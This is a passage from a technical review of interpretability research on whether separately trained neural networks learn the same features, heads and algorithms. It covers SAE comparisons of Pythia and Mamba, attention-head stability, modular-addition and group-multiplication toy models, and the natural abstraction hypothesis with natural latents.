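| Compared with the original Pythia | Small models, ReLU SAEs | Small models, TopK SAEs | Models with 2.8 billion parameters |
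|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new SAEs | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |
| Second Pythia | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

An SAE with random features, matched for size and sparsity, averaged less than 0.2 in the first setting.

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same activations agree at only 0.806, which sets a practical ceiling for any comparison between models. In the first column, Mamba falls 0.319 short of a perfect score. Retraining the SAEs accounts for 0.194 of this, more than twice the 0.081 added by retraining the model, and the change of architecture accounts for the remaining 0.044.

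The searches covered every layer, which probably makes these scores higher than a comparison of single layers would give. The residual stream carries many features from one layer to the next, so a feature's match could be in a neighbouring layer. Mamba also has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidates for each match.

### Correcting for the ceiling

A simple model shows how to correct for SAE noise. Suppose the activity of a dictionary feature is

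a = √r · s + √(1 − r) · e

where s is a signal in the language model, e is noise from SAE training, and both have variance 1. The noise is independent from one SAE to the next. Two SAEs trained on the same model then have a correlation of r. If the corresponding signals in two models have a correlation of ρ, their SAE features have a correlation of rρ. Dividing the measured value by the ceiling r recovers ρ.

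For the small models with ReLU SAEs, this gives 0.725/0.806 = 0.90 for the two Pythias and 0.681/0.806 = 0.84 for Pythia and Mamba. These values are somewhat too high, because even a feature with no real counterpart has a best match with some positive correlation. Subtracting the random score of about 0.2 from both scores before dividing gives 0.87 and 0.80, so the two Pythias agree on much more than the raw 0.725 suggests.

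This correction is rough. It treats SAE error as noise on a feature that both dictionaries contain, although an SAE can also miss a feature altogether. It also uses a ceiling measured on Pythia, and Mamba's SAEs may be noisier. A better method would train several SAEs on each model, keep only the features that recur within the first model, and count how many of them appear in the second.

Wang, Ge and colleagues estimated the effect of architecture by taking each Pythia feature's highest correlation with any Mamba feature and subtracting its highest correlation with any feature in the second Pythia model. The difference was between -0.05 and 0.05 for more than 60 percent of features, and they concluded that these features are present in both architectures. This doesn't quite follow, because a feature with equally poor matches in both models would also have a difference near zero.

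### Simple features match best

Averages also depend on which features a model has. When Wang, Ge and colleagues searched for matches from Mamba to Pythia instead of the reverse, the average rose from 0.68 to 0.74, above the score between the two Pythia models. Mamba is unlikely to be more similar to Pythia than another Pythia model is, and the researchers attribute the result to Mamba's larger share of layers with simple features, which are easy to match closely.

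Features with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Those with more complex meanings usually fall between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 are mostly uninterpretable. GPT-4o's ratings of the features supported this pattern. A low correlation does not always mean that two features represent different concepts. One Pythia feature responded to particular kinds of written works, such as a hymn or a treatise, and its closest match in Mamba responded to words connected with books, videos and events. Their correlation was below 0.4, although they clearly share a theme. For this reason, the researchers could not identify any feature that belonged to only one architecture.

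This is a mixed result for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The firmest agreement is on single tokens, which both models receive directly as input and would have to distinguish anyway. Correlation is hardest to interpret for the features that are most like abstractions.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

Two models might arrange their features in similar ways even if many individual features match imperfectly. Lan, Torr and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using pairs of models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. They paired features that had similar activity, then compared the decoder directions of the paired features.

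One of their measures, representational similarity analysis (RSA), lists the distance between every two features in each model and compares the order of the distances. Suppose that the features for "rage", "joy" and "Tuesday" have these distances:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| rage to joy | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| joy to Tuesday | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| rage to Tuesday | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1, regardless of the features' directions in each model. This result depends on pairing the features correctly. If the researchers had paired "joy" in A with "Tuesday" in B, and "Tuesday" in A with "joy" in B, the first and last distances for B would swap and the rank correlation would fall to −1.

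The other measure, SVCCA, keeps the main directions in each set of features and then applies CCA to them. CCA is unreliable for small groups of features, so a baseline matters. Lan and colleagues compared each score with scores for random pairings of the same features. They found high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, and notable similarity within groups of features related to a single subject, such as emotions.

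These results cover only selected features. The researchers removed pairs that responded mainly to spaces, punctuation and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose most strongly activating tokens shared at least one keyword. Both steps discard likely mismatches, and the first raised the scores considerably. The study therefore gives good evidence that corresponding features have similar relations to one another, but it can't show how many features correspond. The models also differ in size or version, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the random seed.

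### The same function without attention heads

A feature can recur even if two models compute it differently. Wang, Ge and colleagues studied induction, a computation that both of their architectures perform. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again later, the model predicts B. Transformers usually do this with two attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A previous-token head in one layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head in a later layer then finds the token marked with A, which is B.

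Mamba has no attention heads, so the researchers located its version by replacing parts of its internal state with values from a slightly altered text. Replacing the state at layer 17 had the largest effect. A short-range operation in that layer combines A and B and writes the result into the state one token after B, where the model can retrieve it when A appears again. The researchers could not explain this one-token delay, which transformers don't have. The two architectures therefore use the same general procedure but carry it out with different components.

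### Which attention heads recur across training runs

For each token in a text, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and these weights sum to 1. The weights for all the tokens form a table with one row and one column per token. Because the rows and columns correspond to tokens in the text, researchers can compare tables from two models without aligning the models' activation spaces.

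Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, used this to compare heads across 1,210 language models. They trained 24 small designs 50 times each, with 2, 4 or 8 layers, and two versions of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, 5 times each. For a head i in one model, stability is

stability(i) = average over other runs of [max over heads j in the same layer of (average over prompts of cos(Aᵢ, Aⱼ))]

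where Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the two heads' tables of weights for the same prompt, each written out as one long list.

Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. In models with 8 or 12 layers, the least stable layer was usually between 40 and 80 percent of the way through.

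Part of this pattern may come from how the score works. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in the early and late layers resemble the other heads in their own layer more than heads in the middle layers do. A head with many similar neighbours has more chances of a good match in another run, even if no particular head recurs. Subtracting the similarity expected from a random head in the same layer would help separate this effect from the recurrence of particular heads.

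Prompt length raises a similar problem. Stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words, which the researchers interpret as more variation in how tokens interact. But the score also has a minimum that depends on length, so even unrelated heads look somewhat alike on short prompts. For example, if one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, they agree only at the first token, where both must attend to that token because nothing comes before it. The cosine between their tables is then 1/5 = 0.20 for a text of 5 tokens and 1/50 = 0.02 for a text of 50.

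### Training choices, the residual stream and important heads

The choice of optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training, had a large effect on head stability. Switching from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more stable in the attention-only models and in the full models with 8 or 12 layers. Accuracy at predicting text hardly changed. The researchers suspect that heads become unstable when weights grow too large. Consistent with this, layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 designs with at least 4 layers, though it ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. In the 8 designs with 2 layers, the correlation is uninformative because two points always lie on a line.

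Whatever the cause, two equally good ways of training the same architecture can differ quite a lot in how reproducible its attention heads are. So if heads fail to match under one optimizer, that is weak evidence about what other learners would represent when trained on the same data.

Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. This is plausible, since different heads could add up to the same result. But they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with the cosine between attention tables, and a score of 0.9 may not indicate the same degree of stability on both scales.

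To test whether the model relies on its unstable heads, the researchers switched off each head in turn and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. They conclude that in later layers the unstable heads are increasingly the important ones, but acknowledge that the correlations behind this claim are small and noisy. With 8 heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The result suggests little more than that unstable heads can't be dismissed as unused.

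### When heads form and where

Attention tables show whether two heads behave alike, but there are other ways for components to correspond. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five:

| Kind of correspondence | What two models have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | A component that does the same job |
| Developmental | The point in training at which it forms |
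| Positional | The layer or relative depth where it is found |
| Relational | How it works together with other components |
| Configurational | The region or shape it occupies among the weights or activations |

He tested the second and third with previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head he computed the average share of attention that a token gives to the one before it:

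R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens. He tracked the highest value of R in each model over 16 checkpoints.

In all four model sizes, strong previous-token heads appeared around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation across all 36 models. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, and their heads eventually attended more to the previous token.

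The location of the heads varied more. In the smallest model they usually formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Their location showed little consistency across model sizes, except that they tended not to form in the last layers. Trott concludes that the timing of the heads' appearance is systematic but their location is not.

The timing result is convincing at a coarse scale, but the checkpoints are widely spaced around the critical period, with none between steps 512 and 1,000. Two seeds whose heads formed at steps 600 and 950 would look the same. Trott also reports average correlations of 0.99 between the growth curves of different seeds and 0.95 between those of models of different sizes, but any two curves that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly. He measured where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so he partly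 assumes that the heads match in function.

### Four seeds with one overall plan

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared larger patterns of organization. They studied four seeds of a small transformer with two layers, each containing eight attention heads, and measured how every head affects the prediction of individual tokens. Their measure is the susceptibility of a head C for a token y in context x:

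χ = −Cov[change in overall loss when only C varies, loss on y − overall loss]

The covariance is over many small random changes to the trained weights. If changes to a head that harm the model overall are especially harmful to its prediction of y, then χ is negative and the head helps to predict y. If χ is positive, the head works against that prediction. Each token in context has a list of 16 values, one per head. The researchers used UMAP to plot 260,000 of these lists as points on a map, with similar lists close together.

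The four maps look much alike. Each is elongated, with tokens that most heads favour at one end and tokens that most heads suppress at the other. Tokens predictable by induction lie along one side and word endings along the opposite side. All four also have a protruding group of space tokens that follow other spaces, which the researchers call the spacing fin. At step 900, early in training, the first seed's map showed little of this sorting by token type, so the structure does not come from the starting weights or the drawing method alone.

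The similarity of the maps is largely a visual judgement, and UMAP can distort distances. There is firmer evidence in the main directions along which the susceptibilities vary. In every seed, the second of these directions separated the heads involved in induction from most of the others, even though different heads did the work. The table gives each head's layer and number:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
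|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Seeds 1 and 4 use two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 use one of each. The head numbers also change between seeds, but this is not a real difference because numbering within a layer is arbitrary. The seeds place each type of head in the same layer, which is not very informative because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer and these models have only two layers.

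The spacing fin also developed differently across seeds. In seeds 1 and 2, a group of space tokens separated from the main body of the map during training. This did not happen in seeds 3 and 4, and Wang, Baker and colleagues don't know why.

Separate training runs thus produce previous-token and induction heads at roughly the same time, but the layer and number of these heads vary more. These are favourable cases, because keeping track of recent tokens helps almost any model that predicts text. It is less clear whether the middle-layer heads in the study by Bali and colleagues follow the same pattern. If those heads had only moved to another layer, letting each one match a head in any layer of the other model should have removed most of the instability, but it raised the scores only slightly.

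## Small networks whose algorithm is known

For some small mathematical tasks, researchers can list the algorithms a network might learn. They can then train networks on the task, work out which of these algorithms each one has learned, and check whether different random seeds lead to the same one. Nobody can make such a list for language models, so attention heads that behave alike in two models do not show that the models reach their answers by the same steps.

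The standard example is modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to n − 1, and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by n. There are only n² possible inputs, so researchers can test the network on all of them.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

A network can add numbers modulo n by placing them on a circle, with the number t at an angle of k · 360° · t/n, where the whole number k is the frequency. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles and finds the number at the resulting angle.

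In arithmetic mod 12, 8 + 6 = 2. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the angle of 2. At frequency 5, consecutive numbers are 150 degrees apart, so 8 is at 120 degrees and 6 is at 180. Their sum, 300 degrees, is again the angle of 2.

The network gives each candidate answer c a score:

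score(c) = cos(360° · k(a + b − c)/n)

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores only 0.13 higher than the best-scoring wrong answers, but with both frequencies the gap is 1. Networks therefore benefit from using several frequencies.

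The task often gives no reason to prefer one frequency to another. If we multiply every number by 5 (mod 12), all the sums remain correct, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). But a frequency-1 solution becomes a frequency-5 solution. When n is prime, such a relabelling can turn any frequency into any other. For n = 113 there are 56 equivalent frequencies, and the random starting weights can determine which ones a network learns.

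### The same family of solutions, with different members

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended this analysis from modular addition to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. One example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two operations, a and b, and must output ab, the single operation that has the same effect as both together.

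They proposed that networks do this with representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every operation so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c.

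The trace is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, each frequency is a different representation, and the trace is twice the score given above.

Every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations, which cannot be broken down into smaller ones. S₅ has six besides the trivial one. The simplest, called sign, records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Two others use 4 × 4 matrices, two use 5 × 5 and one uses 6 × 6.

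Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds each. In every setting, a few representations accounted for at least 94 percent of the variance in the weights that encode the inputs, averaged over the seeds. They concluded that all the networks used the same algorithm.

The learned representations varied across 50 seeds of the one-hidden-layer network on S₅. The most common were sign and standard, one of the two 4 × 4 representations. The other 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 ones appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. They consistently learned sign early but did not learn the rest strictly in order of matrix size. Transformers learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

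Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks share general principles but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary choice of features. Under strong universality, all the networks would have learned the same features.

### Whether the networks multiply matrices

The second step of the algorithm is the hardest to verify because a ReLU layer cannot directly multiply two matrices. But Chughtai and colleagues could read ρ(ab) from the hidden activations. In one network, removing the part of the activations that carried ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the parts that carried ρ(a) and ρ(b) did not affect the loss.

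Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the groups of rearrangements of five and six objects. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for sign, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued instead that the networks use cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a subgroup divides a group. For example, S₅ divides into five blocks of 24 rearrangements, according to where they move the first object.

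Suppose a neuron tracks whether two successive rearrangements move the object in place 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves that object to some intermediate place, and the second has to move it from there to place 5. The neuron adds two numbers:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the first rearrangement moves place 1 here | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Added if the second moves this place to place 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

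The numbers cancel exactly when both refer to the same intermediate place, so a sum of zero means that the object ends up in place 5. A ReLU also outputs zero for negative sums, but a second neuron with the signs reversed can resolve the ambiguity. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify every rearrangement.

Over 99 percent of the neurons were at least partly concentrated on cosets, and most of these were nearly constant within each block. When Stander and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which computes what the two neurons in the example compute together, the loss fell, as expected from their account.

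Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had described real properties of the neurons but neither had fully explained how the neurons work together. In all 100 of their S₅ networks, the weights had both the representation structure and the coset structure. They showed that a neuron's weights have both structures exactly when they follow how a representation permutes a finite set of vectors. For the standard representation, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced vectors, which S₅ permutes as it does five objects. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, 25 in total.

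This explains why, across seeds, networks learn the standard 4 × 4 representation much more often than the other one of the same size, a pattern that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has 10 members, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. The S₅ network they analysed in detail has only 128 hidden neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested each explanation by trying to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee many correct answers without running the network on every input. Their own explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. It yielded no guarantee for about half of the networks, and the coset explanation yielded none for any of them.

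A proof can fail because its assumptions are needlessly pessimistic, even when the explanation is correct. But in many of the networks where the fuller explanation failed, Wu and colleagues found real departures from it. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors. In others, a quantity that should have been the same for all the neurons in a circuit varied. The networks in this second group also had higher losses and larger weights, so they may have learned a worse solution. Networks with the same architecture and task but different seeds can therefore use the same kind of features and still combine them differently.

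They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not hold, and the effects were in the same direction. Those interventions, including the one with the absolute value, are therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation.

### The clock and the pizza

Even for modular addition, networks can learn more than one algorithm that represents numbers as points on a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Networks with ordinary attention tended to add angles, a method the paper calls the clock. Neel Nanda and others had already found this method in a similar network. It requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and attention can multiply.

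Networks with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight, tended to use another method, which Zhong and colleagues call the pizza. It averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 + 6 (mod 12) at frequency 1, the midpoint lies at 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, it lies at 30 degrees. Both midpoints are on the same line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the angle of 2. The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, and it can do that with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs.

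The weakness of the pizza is that opposite points have their midpoint at the centre. 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 both end up there, although the answers are 10 and 0. The score includes an extra factor that shrinks to zero for such pairs:

pizza score(c) = |cos(180° · k(a − b)/n)| · cos(360° · k(a + b − c)/n)

Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by reducing each network's input encoding to a single circle. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, as the formula predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The complete pizza network avoids these errors by using several circles, which are weak on different pairs.

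When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed the attention from constant to ordinary, the networks switched quite sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched closer to ordinary attention, perhaps because width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. They report that initialization can also affect which algorithm a network learns, but in their results the algorithm depends mainly on the architecture.

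Many networks used neither method in a recognizable form. Among one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 percent had circular encodings by the researchers' strict criterion. Among those with two to four layers, 6 to 12 percent did. The other networks' encodings formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One abstract algorithm for both

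McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem breaks a sum modulo 12 into one modulo 3 and one modulo 4. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that does the same, so the sum modulo 12 is 2.

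A frequency that divides n can supply such a remainder. At frequency 4, the twelve numbers occupy only three points on the circle, one for each remainder modulo 3. Most frequencies that networks learn don't divide n, but they can still narrow down the answer. At frequency 1, the best candidates for 8 + 6 are 1, 2 and 3. Frequency 5 puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so the best candidates there are 9, 2 and 7. Only 2 is on both lists. McCracken and colleagues call these lists approximate cosets. In their account, a network takes a few frequencies, uses neurons to pick out the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and combines them.

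The experiments covered transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a single-frequency wave in *a* and a single-frequency wave in *b*. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves usually preserved accuracy. Fitting the later layers also required waves in *a* + *b* for the transformers, but not for the simpler networks.

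This seems to conflict with the small share of circular networks that Zhong and colleagues found, but they tested something different, the main directions of the input encoding. One of these directions can mix several frequencies even if each neuron uses only one.

### What the abstract description leaves out

A description can fit every run just because it is so general. At the extreme, all accurate networks share the algorithm "give the correct sum". The same worry applies to the natural abstraction hypothesis.

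McCracken and colleagues prove that each first-layer neuron is active on an approximate coset, assuming that the neuron follows a wave. This theorem adds little evidence for a shared algorithm because all sinusoidal functions satisfy it, as they acknowledge in their appendix. Their definition lets an approximate coset extend up to n steps in each direction, so it can contain every number. A wave is positive on one arc of its circle, and any arc longer than a few numbers counts as an approximate coset. The evidence for a shared algorithm is therefore the finding that neurons follow waves.

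The abstract description also loses something that the more specific ones contain:

| Description | Runs that fit it | What it predicts about a network |
|---|---|---|
| A particular set of frequencies | Few | Which answers come close to the correct one |
| Clock or pizza | Many runs with circular encodings | Whether opposite pairs fail when one circle is left |
| Waves at several frequencies | Nearly all that McCracken and colleagues tested | That each frequency narrows down the answer |
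| Correct addition | All accurate runs | Nothing about its internal steps |

Other parts of the work could have turned out to be false, which makes them more informative. One is the number of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network adds up the scores from m randomly chosen frequencies, the correct answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, provided that

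m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

Here ρ is a probability, not a representation. For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the formula requires 4 frequencies for a modulus of n = 59 and 8 for n = 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

The theorem shows that a few frequencies are enough, but not that a trained network will learn only a few. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable input encoding learn all of the roughly n/2 frequencies. Adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this change but can't explain it, so their theory doesn't yet predict the effect of depth. They also found that a single wave fitted the neurons better in wider networks.

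For n = 66, which has several factors, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, although the definition of an approximate coset does not require this. This preference only moderately supports the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem. The researchers had expected networks to learn the exact theorem when n allows it, but the networks often learned one frequency that gives exact cosets alongside others that do not.

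A stronger test would limit the size of an approximate coset and make predictions before training. For a given modulus, width and depth, the theory could predict how many frequencies networks trained from new seeds will learn and which sums will fail when one frequency is removed. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but they did not test other groups. For permutations, they rely on the coset account of Stander and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues had already found incomplete. A proof of accuracy like the one Wu and colleagues attempted would show whether approximate cosets explain more.

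### How far this carries over to natural data

These tasks probably exaggerate some differences between seeds. When n is prime, all the frequencies are equivalent, so nothing in the data favours one over another. Natural data rarely contain such perfect ties. For example, no relabelling of photographs turns dogs into chairs and leaves everything else unchanged. The representations of S₅ are not equivalent, and networks trained on it from different seeds were more alike. They often learned the sign and standard representations and never the 6 × 6 one. Natural concepts might likewise recur at different rates depending on how useful they are or how many neurons they need.

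In other ways the tasks make agreement easier. One exact rule generates all the data, and the networks learn it perfectly. A photograph, by contrast, may offer many partial cues to the right answer, and a network can do well without using all of them. Brown and colleagues point out that much research on toy models is done in the hope that the methods will also work on larger models, and that it relies on the conjecture that different networks learn similar things. Their own image classifiers did not converge on the same neurons.

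Identifying the algorithm is also much harder with natural data. Stander and colleagues had advantages such as access to every possible input, a small network and a well-understood mathematical task, but they still disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues about which algorithm the networks had learned.

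## What the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts about repeated runs

Two training runs can share a subspace but have different neurons. Such a result could count for or against the natural abstraction hypothesis, depending on what its proponents claim about a learner's internals. They have made several claims, and some could be true while others are false.

### The separate claims

John Wentworth, who developed the hypothesis, divided it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). Abstractability is the claim that small summaries of systems in the environment hold the information that matters far away from those systems. Human-compatibility is the claim that people's everyday concepts are these summaries, and convergence is the claim that a wide variety of learners acquire them.

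Wentworth proposed testing abstractability and human-compatibility by simulating a system in detail, calculating what information reaches its distant parts, and checking whether that information is small in amount and recognizable to people. To test convergence, he proposed training a learner in a simulated environment whose abstractions are already known, then looking for those abstractions inside the learner. Repeated training runs bear mainly on convergence, because whether abstractability is true does not depend on anyone training a network.

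Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, divided the convergence claim further into four claims: most learners acquire subsets of the same abstractions, these abstractions form a roughly discrete set, general-purpose learners can acquire any of them, and both people and machine learning models use them.

A learner could track a gear's rotational velocity ω and its temperature T, or mixtures such as ω + T and ω − T. Both pairs contain the same information and span the same plane, but if abstractions are discrete, learners should use ω and T themselves. Two runs that learn the same subspace but different basis directions would therefore support the claim that learners acquire the same information, but not the claim that abstractions are discrete. Gerasimov and colleagues found roughly this pattern among unstable SAE features, though it may reflect how SAEs divide the subspace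 rather than how the model does.

The word "subsets" also allows different runs to learn different features. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite the group-multiplication networks of Chughtai and colleagues as evidence against strong forms of universality, because different runs learned different representations. But every run on the group S₅ learned representations from the same short list, as one would expect if learners acquire subsets of a discrete set. Almost any two runs fit this description unless someone writes the list in advance, which is possible for S₅ because group theory supplies the list, but nobody has one for photographs.

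In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader accepted that useful abstractions exist but doubted that there is a unique natural set of them, because languages, cultures and rival schools within a single science often divide up the same subject differently. Wentworth's reply to another reader partly addresses this. He claims that two people who both have a concept, such as snow, won't have slightly different versions of it. He doesn't claim that every mind uses every abstraction, and people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow.

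Interpretability researchers who want to use the hypothesis usually need one more claim to be true, that they can find the abstractions inside a network. This claim could be false even if the others were true, because a network might use an abstraction without storing it anywhere easy to locate.

| Claim | What repeated runs can test |
|---|---|
| The environment has small summaries | Nothing, since this concerns the environment alone |
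| People use these summaries as concepts | Nothing, unless the study also measures human concepts |
| Learners acquire the same information | Whether information in one run is also present in another |
| The abstractions form a discrete set | Whether runs divide that information in the same way |
| Researchers can find them inside a network | Whether each run represents them in identifiable units, directions or subspaces |

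### Natural latents

The most precise version of the hypothesis uses natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define a natural latent Λ by two conditions on a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

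Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. Real examples usually satisfy these conditions only approximately. The redundancy error is the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the bits of uncertainty about Λ that remain after seeing Xᵢ.

Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two batches of five. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two batches, and let Λ be which coin was drawn. Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are independent given the coin. Redundancy holds approximately, because seeing one batch reduces the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to about 0.04 bits on average. If each batch were a single flip, 0.47 bits would remain, and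 Λ would be a poor natural latent.

Both conditions are necessary. The day's weather satisfies neither. The combination of coin and weather satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because the flips don't reveal the weather. A variable that is always zero satisfies redundancy but not mediation.

Many systems have no interesting natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value whether one calculates it from X₁ or from X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once that value is known. Temperature nearly meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate, and chaotic motion removes almost every other connection between chunks that are far apart.

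### When one learner's concepts determine another's

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latents. They assume that both latents satisfy mediation, and prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The exact case has a short proof. Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, so it equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of Bob's latent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Since f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also always equal, they must be constant given that value. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's.

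For the converse, Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever latent Bob uses. Bob could use X₁, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, or he could likewise use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy.

In the example with two coins, Bob might track the coin together with the weather, or memorize the first batch of flips. The approximate theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's, to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. If the mediation error is zero and the redundancy error is 0.043 bits, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most 0.086 bits of uncertainty about which coin Alice has in mind.

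Wentworth and Lorell work through a case in which the two latents differ more. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. One latent is the coin's bias, which satisfies mediation. The other is the median of a batch, which shows whether most of the flips were heads. The two batches nearly always have the same median, and the redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The bias must therefore determine the median to within about 0.12 bits. The median doesn't determine the bias, because the median is not a natural latent. Even if Carol already knows that most flips were heads, when she sees 900 heads in one batch she should expect roughly 900 in the other.

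If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's, so the two contain the same information, possibly under different labels. Alice might call the coins "heads-heavy" and "tails-heavy" while Bob calls them 7 and −3.

### What the theorem leaves open for trained networks

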